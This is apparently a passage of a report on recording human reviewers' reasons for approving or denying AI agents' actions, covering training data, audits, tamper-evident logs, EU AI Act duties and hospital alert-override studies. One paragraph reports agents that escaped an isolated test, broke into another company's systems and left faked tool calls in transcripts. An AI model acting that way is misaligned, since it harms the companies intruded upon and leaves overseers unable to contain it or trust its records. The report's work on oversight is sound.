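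The table is also accurate only if every code is right. If reviewers put a wrong code on one of the ten bad actions and two of the 20 good ones, the training data will have 11 negative examples, two of which are good actions. Codes used for training therefore need stricter checks than codes used for a monthly count. Two people could code each denial separately and leave out any they disagree on. In its instructions, the Qwen Team requires every label to quote the user's words and prefers "neutral" when the message is ambiguous. A company could similarly exclude any denial whose sentence doesn't support its code.

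### Actions that nobody reviewed

Approval records cover only the actions that triggered a prompt. Suppose the same agent took another 19,000 actions without review, and 0.5% of them were bad. That would be 95 bad actions, nearly twice as many as among the 1,000 people reviewed. The training data would contain none of them. A developer shouldn't label unreviewed actions as good just because nobody objected.

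Standing rules make the gap larger. Once a rule lets the agent assign the billing-viewer role without asking, reviewers stop seeing those assignments, including any that go to the wrong person. Denials leave a different gap, because nobody finds out what the denied action would have done. If reviewers always refuse server restarts during working hours, the company can't learn from its records whether those restarts would have been safe.

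Reviewing a small random sample of unprompted actions would help with the first problem. A sample of one in 100 would contain 190 actions, probably including about one bad one. That is too few bad actions to train on, but enough to reveal a serious gap in the approval rules over several months. Developers can sometimes run denied actions in a test environment, where a mistake does no harm.

### When reviewers disagree

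Reviewers can make different decisions about an action and still agree about what is wrong with it. In the first billing example, one reviewer denied the action, one narrowed it and one escalated it, but all three doubted the administrator role. A program that made labels from their decisions alone might produce a negative example from the denial, a corrected pair from the narrowing and nothing from the escalation. A developer who also had their reasons could use the narrowing as the main example and the denial as support for it.

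Other disagreements are about policy. If one reviewer always gives contractors 7 days of access and another gives them 14, training on both teaches the agent to guess which reviewer will be on duty. A majority vote would hide the policy question without answering it. The company should choose a policy first, then relabel the records to match or leave them out of the training data. Shahid and colleagues' warning against treating overrides as ground truth also applies.

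Rules have the same difficulty. TellOnce learns from one user at a time and lets that user's later feedback replace an earlier rule. If a company shared one set of rules among many reviewers, the most recent person to comment could overturn a decision by the account owner. Before changing a rule, the software would need to compare the reviewers' authority, which the decision record contains. It would also have to find the right rule to change. In a test of 16 corrections, TellOnce chose the right kind of update in 15, and also chose the right rule in 13 of those. Most of its mistakes came when several rules were similar, as they often would be if many people wrote them.

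### Rules that outlive their cause

Suppose a reviewer denies a role change because the company is moving its accounts to a new system, and saves the rule "Do not change roles." The move ends a week later, but the rule stays in force. TellOnce removes a requirement only when a user explicitly retracts it, which protects users from losing rules by accident. But reviewers may never be reminded to retract this one, because the agent stops proposing role changes or software blocks them before they reach a person.

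A recorded reason lets someone notice when the cause of a rule has gone. "Accounts are moving to the new system until 16 October" gives the rule an end date, while "Not now" doesn't. Software can prompt the rule's author for an expiry date or an event that ends the rule, then send the rule back to them when the date arrives or the event happens. It can also count how often each rule blocks an action, but the count can only suggest which rules to reread. A rule that blocks many actions may be working as intended or out of date, and one that blocks none may be useless, or the agent may have learned from it to avoid the action.

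Old rules also make current ones harder to retrieve. As Zhou and colleagues increased the number of stored rules from 47 to 497, the share of relevant rules that TellOnce found for a task fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. The irrelevant share of the rules it showed the agent rose from about 15% to 30%.

The effects of outdated training data are harder to remove. If the company changes its access policy in January, a developer can use the policy version in each record to leave out decisions made under the old one. But a model already trained on those decisions will keep what it learned until someone retrains it or overrides it with a rule. Gao and colleagues add that further training can undo safety properties that a model's developer tested before release, so each round needs new tests. A standing rule is better for a policy that changes several times a year, and training is better kept for actions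 that would be wrong under any policy, such as giving access to the wrong person.

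## Using the records in audits and investigations

Developers use decision records to change an agent's future behavior, while investigators and auditors use them to judge what has already happened. An investigator tries to explain one case, and an auditor looks for problems that show up only across many cases.

### Reconstructing one case

Suppose that in May 2027 the company learns that a competitor has copies of its invoices. The cloud account's own log shows that contractor-17 downloaded them on 20 October 2026. The account owner had let the contractor read invoices, so that decision, which is in the narrowing record shown earlier, comes under suspicion.

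| Question | What the decision records show | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | An administrator role with no end date | The user's request, which was for read-only access |
| What did the owner see? | A saved copy of the prompt, with the first reviewer's question | The contract, if the prompt linked to it |
| Who decided? | Reviewer 08 escalated, and the owner narrowed the role to billing viewer until 12 October | Sign-in records for that afternoon |
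| Under what authority? | Access policy 4.2 and the owner's role on that day | The permission system's history |
| Why? | "The contract covers reading invoices only and ends on 12 October." | The contract |

The access the owner approved should have ended eight days before the download, so the investigator looks for a later change. A search for contractor-17 shows that on 12 October the agent moved the end date to 31 October, and that no person reviewed the change. Four days earlier, a reviewer had created a standing rule that let the agent assign the billing-viewer role without asking, and had recorded the reason as "These are always fine."

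The owner's reason shows why the extension was a mistake. The contractor had no more work to do, and the standing rule should have covered end dates as well as roles. Without that reason, the investigator might have thought that 12 October was an arbitrary date and that moving it was sensible. The records still can't show whether the contractor passed on the invoices or somebody stole the contractor's password.

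An ordinary log would show only that the agent made a permitted change on 12 October. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that such a log isn't enough to settle many legally important questions. To establish whether a person could have intervened, a record has to show who had the authority to stop the action and whether they had time to do so. To establish whether delegated authority was valid, it has to show that someone had granted it, that nobody had revoked it and that it covered this action at that moment. The record of the extension in the billing case therefore needs to link to the standing rule, and the rule to someone entitled to make it.

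Janssen supports this by working through four such questions and showing what information each one needs. A planned experiment would give records with different amounts of this information to three panels of experts and compare their answers, but Janssen hasn't reported any results.

Some failures don't appear in any single record. In one of Janssen's examples, an agent reads confidential documents about a business deal, and another agent sends a message to a trading desk. Each action is allowed, and a breach occurs only if information from the documents ends up in the message. Two reviewers could approve these actions for good reasons, and an investigator would still need to check whether information passed from the documents to the message.

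The evidence may also be in several places. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains all of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that there is no shared way to combine the evidence when the work crosses company boundaries. In the billing case, the cloud provider may hold the download log, so the company needs to get a copy before the provider deletes the log.

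### Finding patterns

An auditor can calculate how often reviewers deny or narrow actions for each reason, then compare the rates across agent versions, policies and reviewers. Suppose the company's agents propose 1,000 role assignments in September and 1,000 in October, and the number that reviewers deny or narrow for "Excessive scope" rises from 20 to 50. A rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but at least three causes could produce the same totals.

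| Possible cause | Breakdown | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear policy | Reviewer 08 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| | Reviewer 11 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| New code list | "Excessive scope" | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| | "No end date" | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | Merged into "Excessive scope" |
| Different requests | For employees | 9 of 900 (1%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |
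| | For contractors | 11 of 100 (11%) | 44 of 400 (11%) |

In the unclear-policy case, the company changed its access policy on 1 October from allowing contractors "read-only access" to allowing "the minimum access their work requires". Reviewer 08 still accepts a role that can read every invoice, while Reviewer 11 narrows it to one project's invoices and writes reasons such as "Only needs project A". Both readings are reasonable, so the company should rewrite the policy before anyone tries to correct the agent.

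If the company merged two codes, only the labels have changed, because the counts for the two September codes add up to 50, the same as the October total. If the mix of requests changed, the agent is no worse at either kind, but it now handles four times as many contractor requests, which it has always handled less well. Improving how it handles them may now be worthwhile.

These causes can be hard to distinguish. If Reviewer 11 handles most of the contractor requests, a change in the mix of requests could look like a disagreement about policy. The auditor can test this by having both reviewers separately decide the same 30 past requests. A new agent version could also produce the same rise, so the auditor should compare the rates before and after each release.

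An auditor who compares many breakdowns of the records will find some changes that are due to chance. With 11 codes and ten reviewers, there are 110 month-to-month comparisons, and five or six of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if nothing had really changed. The auditor should treat a rise found this way as a lead, then read the written reasons or see whether it continues the next month.

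### The US federal sentencing form

US federal courts have long used one form for both purposes. Federal judges consult guidelines that recommend a range of sentences. Under section 3553(c) of title 18 of the US Code, a judge must give reasons for a sentence in open court. A judge who goes outside the range must also give specific reasons in writing, on a form called the Statement of Reasons. The form has boxes to tick for factors such as the defendant's age or military service, and space for an explanation.

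The explanation matters on appeal. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court listed failure to explain a sentence adequately as an error that appeals courts should look for. But an adequate explanation can be short. In *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018), the Court let a judge explain a reduced sentence on a different, very brief form, because the case was simple and the reasons were clear from the wider record.

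The form also provides statistics. Section 994(w) of title 28 requires courts to send the form, the judgment and other documents to the US Sentencing Commission within 30 days of the judgment. The Commission handles more than 60,000 cases a year and publishes counts of the reasons. A judge can give several reasons for one sentence, so the reasons outnumber the cases.

The sentencing data also include an example of a change in categories. The guidelines used to distinguish departures, which they provided for, from variances, which rest on the judge's broader powers under the statute. In November 2025 the Commission removed most of the guidelines' provisions for departures. Judges may now record as variances sentences they would once have recorded as departures, so a rise in variances after that date doesn't necessarily mean that judges are sentencing differently.

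Judges have a hearing and a detailed report on the defendant before they decide, while a reviewer of an agent's actions may have half a minute. Judges also know that an appeal court may read their reasons and send the case back. A company that wants similar care from its reviewers would need someone to read and reply to a sample of their reasons.

### What a recorded reason proves

A recorded reason shows what the reviewer stated at the time. It may not be what caused the decision, because people can be wrong about why they chose something.

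The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they hadn't chosen, such as its earrings.

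Other psychologists dispute how widely such results apply. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) suggest that the shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the pair they had looked at last. Position affected the order in which they looked, so the shoppers may have been right that position wasn't why they preferred a pair. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can report quite accurately on what they are paying attention to if asked during a task or just after it. People are less reliable when they have to work out a cause later.

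This is a good reason to record the explanation when the reviewer decides, and to ask "What is wrong with this action?" instead of "What influenced you?" A reviewer can usually point to a problem in the prompt, but may not notice the effect of being tired. Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session, and a reviewer who has stopped reading is unlikely to record that beside an approval. Only comparing many decisions can reveal that kind of influence.

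An investigator can often check a reviewer's stated reason without knowing whether it caused the decision. Suppose an agent proposes giving a contractor a role, and the reviewer denies the request and records the reason "This role can delete servers." If that is true and the contractor only needed to read invoices, the denial was sound, even if the reviewer was mainly annoyed by the interruption. But if the reviewer then approves the same role for three other contractors doing similar work, the reason is still true but doesn't explain why the decisions differed, and an auditor should look for another explanation.

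### Protecting records from alteration

After an incident, the people who made the decisions may have both a motive and the means to change the log. Append-only storage makes this harder by letting software add records but not edit or delete them. A hash chain lets someone else detect a change. The software calculates a hash from each record together with the hash of the record before it:

hash of record n = H(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)

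In Sharif's draft format, the software uses each record's hash when it writes the next record. If someone later changes "ends 12 October" to "ends 31 October" in the owner's decision, that record's hash will no longer match the one the software used.

But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash. They can also delete the newest records, which leaves a shorter chain with no broken links. To detect either change, an auditor needs a copy of a recent hash that the company can't alter. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends placing such hashes in an append-only public log, among other methods. It also recommends that outsiders be able to check the records without special access to the company's systems, because a log that only the company can verify is weaker evidence.

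These protections don't make a record true. If a reviewer enters a false reason, the hash chain preserves it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed records that link an agent's sessions to the code they produced. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true or that nothing relevant is missing, and doesn't prevent deletion. They also describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and a hash chain would have preserved those calls too.

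A chain also can't reveal an action that the software never recorded. The best check is a log from a separate system. If the cloud account's log shows 412 role changes in a month, and the company can match only 409 of them to a decision record or a standing rule, someone should look into the other three.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which include many systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and some used in regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants may well be high-risk, while one that assigns cloud roles probably isn't. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes, however, that working in one of the areas the Act lists doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

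Four articles matter most for decision records. The text of three of them is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26*. In the table, a provider develops or sells the system, and a deployer uses it.

| Article | Main duty | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works | Provider |
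| 14 | The design must let people understand the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it | Provider |
| 19 | Keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, if the provider controls them | Provider |
| 26 | Assign competent people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | Deployer |

None of these articles requires a reviewer to write down a reason. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but not that they explain why they did. Article 12 requires a log to identify the people involved only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people usually have to confirm a match. It's also unclear whether a reason typed into an approval prompt counts as part of the "automatically generated" logs that companies have to keep.

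Some writers think a log needs more than this to meet the Act's aims. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, a log should show not only inputs, outputs and errors but also when authority passed between person and AI, when a person checked the work and who made the final decision. Janssen argues more narrowly that Article 12 doesn't require such detail on its face, but that a company without it may be unable to show that the oversight under Article 14 was real. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly warns deployers that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight, and that they need to show who the reviewer was, what authority that person had and what should have made them intervene.

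Compliance tools interpret the Act differently. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) treats an operator ID as a mandatory log field, although Article 12 does not list one for most systems. *Traccia* (2026) stores the approval decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments, so its records can lack a reason. A company could follow all four articles without recording any reasons, but it might then struggle to answer a request under Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the main elements.

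These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left the wording of the four articles unchanged. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit.
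- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission can also limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 if the product's own rules protect people equally well. It can't limit Article 26 in this way.

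### Privacy and retention

A record that identifies a reviewer also shows when that employee was at their desk, how long they took to decide and how often they disagreed with colleagues. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs showed which customer organisation had used its AI but not which person. The company would have had to redesign its sign-in and logging systems to identify individual overseers, and doing so might have conflicted with data privacy.

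Replacing reviewers' names with hashes gives only limited protection. In a company with 500 employees, anyone who has the staff list and knows the method can hash all 500 names and find the match. A random code is safer if the list linking codes to names is stored separately. An auditor can then compare reviewers by code, and an investigator can ask for a name when a case requires it. The company should also tell reviewers who can see their records and whether managers may use them in appraisals. Reviewers who expect to be punished for writing "I wasn't sure" will probably stop writing it.

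The text may concern other people too. European data protection law lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, so contractor-17 might read what reviewers wrote. Reviewers should therefore keep to facts about the request. "The contract ends on 12 October" is safer than a guess about the contractor's honesty and more useful to an investigator.

Append-only storage makes it difficult to delete personal data. One solution is to keep the free-text reason outside the chain and put only its hash in the chain, so the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. But a short reason such as "Too broad" is easy to guess from its hash, so the software should add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

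Six months is a minimum under the Act, and it may be too short. On 5 April 2027, a company that deleted its records after exactly six months would have lost the owner's decision, a month before it learned about the invoices. The retention period should depend on how long such problems usually take to surface. The company also needs a way to stop automatic deletion as soon as an investigation begins. It can keep monthly counts of reason codes for much longer than the sentences, since the counts contain little personal data.

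FINOS suggests matching the amount of logging to the stakes, in four tiers. The last column applies them to the billing case.

| Tier | Suggested for | What the company keeps | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work with human oversight | Basic security events, and a written justification for keeping so little | Almost nothing about the decision |
| 1 | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Data sources, tool calls, times and outcomes | What happened, but not why |
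| 2 | Systems with significant business impact | Tier 1, plus reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call | The agent's account of its purpose |
| 3 | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | Tiers 1 and 2, plus full context and protection against tampering | The whole case, if the log includes the reviewer's reason |

FINOS considers that Tier 3 meets Article 12's basic logging requirement and that Tiers 0 and 1 don't, but it doesn't say whether Tier 2 does. This is FINOS's own reading of the law, not a regulator's.

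Tier 0 relies on human oversight instead of a detailed log. That makes sense if a leak of the log would do more harm than a mistake by the agent. But if a reviewer is the main safeguard, the company still needs some evidence that the reviewer did the job. It could keep the decision, the reason code and the reviewer's code, and discard the prompt and the text.

FINOS's upper tiers cost more, largely because the agent has to write out its reasoning. Some model providers also hide part of that reasoning from their customers. A one-sentence reason from the reviewer is much cheaper to store, and no model provider can withhold it. FINOS wants companies to document how human approval affected a decision, but none of its tiers specifically includes the reviewer's reason, so a company that adopts them should add it.

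## When the recorded reasons say nothing

A company can require a reason for every risky decision, protect the records from alteration, keep them for years and still learn nothing from them. Two hospitals in Riyadh had a similar problem. Their software required doctors to choose a reason whenever they overrode a medication alert, and in two and a half years it stored more than four million choices that explain almost nothing about why they did so.

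### What doctors recorded in Riyadh

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers June 2015 to December 2017. The software raised 4,446,730 alerts, and doctors overrode 4,231,743 of them (95.2%). For each override, they had to pick a reason from a menu, and then a free-text box appeared.

| Recorded reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
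| "Physician Approved Override" | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| "No Overridden Reason Selected" | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| "Physician Clinical Judgement" | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| "Physician Addressed" | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| Six other codes | 102,244 | 2.4% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

"Physician Approved Override" only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert, and "No Overridden Reason Selected" means that no reason was given. Together they make up 81% of the records. Most of the other codes show that somebody looked at the alert, but none gives a fact about the patient or the drug. For example, a pharmacist who reads "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" doesn't learn what the doctor concluded.

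Some of those reviews can't have happened as recorded. Doctors chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug interaction alerts, so they must have chosen it at least 19,510 times for alerts about something else, such as a duplicate drug.

About two-thirds of the free-text entries were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Others, such as "DR DECISOON", restated the decision. A few were useful, including one explaining that a patient was struggling with refills due at different times, so staff had handed over all the prescriptions at once.

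The empty reasons don't show that the decisions were bad. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 244 (79%) appropriate. The true share was probably higher, because the sample contained similar numbers of most kinds of alert, whereas in practice four-fifths of alerts were about duplicate drugs, which doctors usually had good cause to override. Weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each kind of alert gives roughly 87%.

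Drug allergy alerts accounted for 35 of the 63 overrides that the pharmacists judged inappropriate, but the counts of recorded reasons don't show this. Similarly, if an agent's log is full of entries like "Approved by reviewer", an auditor has to go back to the proposed actions to find out which approvals were sound.

### Why people leave empty reasons

Several causes can produce the same empty record, and they call for different remedies.

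The most obvious cause is the number of prompts. For inpatients in Riyadh, the software raised 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) proposes that people facing this many alerts stop reading them and override them out of habit. If the reason menu always appears at the same point, choosing a code can become part of the habit. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US health agency AHRQ, also reports that fatigue increases with exposure to alerts. Khan and Schnipper cite a large US health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is just under five seconds per alert, which is enough to click a code but not to think much about it.

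Volume alone doesn't always have this effect. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert that appeared 12,872 times a week before a redesign and 42,527 times a week afterwards. The researchers considered 0.6% of text responses erroneous before the redesign and 0.5% after. The redesign also changed the alert's format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of volume, but it does show that hundreds of thousands of text entries can include very few erroneous ones.

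Uninformative codes are a separate problem, because even careful people can't use them to record their reasons. A doctor in Riyadh who had thought hard about a drug interaction had no code for their conclusion. The hospital in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) had better codes, such as "Patient tolerated before", but anyone who chose a code couldn't add a comment. On an approval prompt for an AI agent's action, "Not appropriate" and "Reviewer's decision" would be as uninformative as "Physician Approved Override".

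Convenient defaults also let people answer without deciding. The Riyadh menu accepted "No Overridden Reason Selected" as an answer to a required question. A prefilled answer is riskier because people can submit it without noticing. In the kidney-disease trial described earlier, the alert came with the recommended orders already ticked. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently signed for a drug by mistake and the patient pointed it out. Reviewers can make the same mistake with a reason code, so no code should be preselected. A suggested policy reference carries the same risk, so the record should show whether the reviewer confirmed it or left it in place.

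Fear of blame is harder to document. In *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) collected 560 justifications that 50 clinicians wrote in three pilot studies in Chicago. The clinicians were ordering opioids, risky drugs for older patients or tests that guidelines advised against, and they knew that colleagues could read the justification in the patient's chart. The justifications averaged 28.7 characters, and many were stock phrases such as "benefits outweigh risk" or "risk and benefits discussed".

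Three physicians then rated whether each justification described an appropriate decision. They had to discuss 70% of the justifications before settling on a rating, and rated 65% "uncertain". Someone worried about blame might choose the stock phrases because they sound responsible and contain nothing that a critic could check. But the phrases are also quick to type, and Brown and colleagues didn't ask the clinicians why they used them. In the trial by Meeker and colleagues, having to write a justification that colleagues could see reduced antibiotic prescribing, but if fear does play a part, the same visibility may also lead people to write defensively. A reviewer who expects someone to trace the next incident to her approval has a similar reason to write "Reviewed and acceptable".

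Finally, people may stop explaining because nobody seems to read what they write. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who use or manage alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinician described writing a note to the pharmacy to explain an override and then seeing the alert again. A doctor who helps design the alerts knew of no way for users to report problems except a comment box, and said the comments were "very angry" most of the time. A member of the technical staff said the team had fallen behind on reviewing old alerts. Aaron and colleagues had found angry comments to be a good guide to broken alerts in the hospital group, since renamed, that includes Brigham and Women's.

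These interviews show that some people felt ignored, but not how many. Only four of about 444 clinicians replied to the first invitation, and colleagues suggested the other 11 clinicians who took part, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

### Checks that a team can run

A team can look for empty reasons without reading every record. Each check below can give false alarms, though, and can also miss empty reasons, especially once reviewers know about the check.

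| Check | Looks bad although the reasons are good | Looks good although the reasons are empty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest code | The agent keeps making the same mistake | Reviewers click whichever code is nearest |
| Share of "None of these" | The agent has a new fault that the list doesn't cover | Reviewers pick another code to avoid writing a sentence |
| Repeated text | One accurate sentence fits 30 similar denials | A reviewer gets a language model to reword "looks wrong" 30 times |
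| Time taken | An expert recognises a familiar request | The prompt stays open during a phone call |
| Agreement when a second person codes a sample | Two codes have overlapping definitions | Nearly every record has the same vague code |
| Promised follow-up | The reviewer checked in a system that the log doesn't cover | The reviewer opened the right page and closed it again |

The Riyadh data would have failed the check on the most common code but passed the one on "Other", which doctors chose for only 0.8% of overrides. The reasons recorded at the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* look much more informative. Doctors there said that they would monitor the patient in 33.0% of overrides, that they would adjust the dose in 27.1%, and that the patient already tolerated the combination in 25.7%. They selected no reason in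 only 13%.

Reasons as varied as these can still be uninformative. The two most common are promises, and the codes alone can't show whether anyone kept them. A plausible code also doesn't mean the decision was sound. Similar reasons were the most common in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, yet the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies reviewed.

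Looking at how each person uses the codes is more useful. In the 2018 study, intensive-care staff could override an alert with the code "Inaccurate warning". Only 22 of 493 people ever used it, and the person who used it most chose it for 39% of their overrides. The researchers inferred from this that people chose the code deliberately. They then checked 93 of these overrides against patients' charts.

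| Kind of alert | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Dose | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 0 of 15 |

Like the angry comments about broken alerts, "Inaccurate warning" is close to a reviewer's reason for denying an agent's action. It was a good sign of a faulty allergy alert but useless for interaction alerts, where the people who chose it were dismissing accurate warnings. A team should therefore check its codes separately for each tool. "Wrong target" might be reliable for emails, where the reviewer knows the recipients, but unreliable for servers with similar names. "Inaccurate warning" was also rare, at 1.0% of all overrides, so anyone who looked only at the most common codes would have missed it.

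Software can also look for codes that don't fit the action, like the 19,510 in Riyadh. On an agent's records, "Too many recipients" beside a payment would be a clear sign of careless clicking. If the team shows only the codes that fit, it loses this evidence, because careless reviewers will click one of those instead. To keep some of it, the team might include one code that can't apply on a small random share of prompts. Reviewers who notice may find this irritating, and it only catches people who click almost at random.

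Length is a poor test of a free-text reason. In the Chicago justifications, "kidney stone" is three characters longer than "discussed", but it explains why the patient needed a painkiller. A time limit is no better, since a reviewer can paste a long sentence in a second. The pasted sentence may be true if the agent has repeated a mistake.

Recoding a sample is a stronger check, but high agreement doesn't show that the reasons are informative. Two people who code 100 records marked "Not appropriate" may agree on nearly all of them and learn nothing about the agent. A more direct test is to separate the written reasons for ten denials from the proposed actions, shuffle them and ask a colleague to match them up. Guessing gives one correct match on average. Given an email, a refund and a role assignment, the colleague should easily match "This role can delete servers" to the role assignment,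 but "Not appropriate" could fit any of the three.

If all ten actions in this test are overly broad role assignments, even good reasons will be hard to tell apart, so the sample should mix different kinds of action. A reviewer can also pass by copying a detail from the prompt. "Denied role for contractor-17" is easy to match but doesn't explain the denial, so the colleague should also note what each reason adds to the decision. Nobody has yet tried this test on reviewers of agents, so a team would have to work out what a normal score is.

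### Whether people do what they promised

Some reasons commit the person to a later action, and other records can show whether they took it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* is the most detailed study that makes this kind of check. The researchers set aside the inappropriate overrides, then looked in patients' charts for evidence supporting the doctors' reasons for the rest.

| Reason chosen | Evidence the researchers looked for | Found |
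|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | An order for the right test within a set time, from three days to 12 weeks | 43 of 121 (35.5%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | A changed dose, or monitoring if the alert suggested no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Enough time since the newer drug was started (five half-lives) | 63 of 78 (80.8%) |
| "Other", with nothing written | A possible reason in the patient's notes | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |

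When doctors chose "will monitor" as their reason, the monitoring happened only about a third of the time, even though they could order tests from the alert itself. When they chose "other" and left the box blank, most of the patients' notes contained a possible reason. In 47 of the 80 cases, for example, a doctor had previously prescribed both drugs together. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because it is much easier to find a possible reason in someone's notes than a particular test ordered on time. Still, a team that judged these records by their codes alone would have worried about the blank entries and missed the monitoring that wasn't done.

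Based on the published percentages, staff physicians, despite their experience, did what their reason implied in about 47% of cases, compared with about 75% for everyone else. The researchers didn't compare the groups reason by reason, so the gap may only reflect staff physicians choosing "will monitor" more often.

The study probably overstates how often promises are broken, because it covered the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. A missing test doesn't always mean a broken promise, since the patient may have stopped taking the drug or had the test somewhere else.

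Override rates alone can also make alerts look less effective than they are. In the kidney-disease trial, doctors overrode about 60% of the alerts. Yet Samal and colleagues report that doctors who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% where doctors saw no alerts. Some doctors evidently dismissed the alert and then followed its advice elsewhere in the software.

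Follow-up should be easier to check when an agent takes the action, because most of the systems agents act on keep a log. If a reviewer approves the deletion of 400 old accounts with the code "Will check afterwards", software can see whether she opened the list of deleted accounts by the next day. But she could open the list and close it straight away, which would produce another empty record. It would be better to ask her how many accounts she checked and how many she restored. Even then, a completed check would show that she followed up, but not that it was safe to delete the accounts before checking them.

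### Remedies and the evidence for them

None of the evaluations below involved people who review an agent's actions, so for agents all of these remedies are untested.

Hospitals have the most experience with reducing the number of prompts. Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a programme called Clickbusters, in which clinicians volunteered to review alerts. VUMC (2022) reports that they removed some alerts, changed when or for whom others appeared, and left some alone. Volunteers earned points and prizes based on their overall impact on the system. This could tempt people to remove useful alerts, but the programme's sponsors or a clinical committee had to decide on each recommended change. Vanderbilt Health credits the programme with fewer alerts and more engaged clinicians. This is the hospital's own account, and fewer alerts don't necessarily lead to better reasons for overriding those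 that remain.

Many unnecessary prompts go to the wrong person or appear at the wrong time, and removing these takes little effort. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found an emergency-department alert that appeared by accident when a doctor from an outpatient clinic opened the patient's record. Another appeared if a doctor started checking a patient's medications before the pharmacist had finished. Neither doctor could have given a reason related to the patient. Similarly, someone in marketing who receives an approval prompt about cloud roles will record a reason unrelated to the merits of the proposed action.

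A change based directly on users' feedback can still fail. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* describes how a team spent a week asking users about a flu vaccination alert. The obstacle nurses mentioned most was a mistaken belief that they weren't allowed to order the vaccine themselves. The team reworded the alert to say that they could, then compared the two versions in a five-week randomised trial. The new wording made almost no difference to how often the alert appeared. The team then looked more closely at when the alert appeared and what responses it offered. A company with many reviewers could test a new approval prompt in the same way before relying on it.

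There is less evidence for shortening the list of reasons than for tailoring it to the case. Wright and colleagues found that the sites with only three options had the highest and the lowest share of overrides with a reason. The 2018 study cites earlier work in which tailoring the reasons to the alert raised the rate of appropriate responses by about 12%. The researchers in Riyadh also recommend tailored lists, along with training and a guarantee of confidentiality when the entries are analysed.

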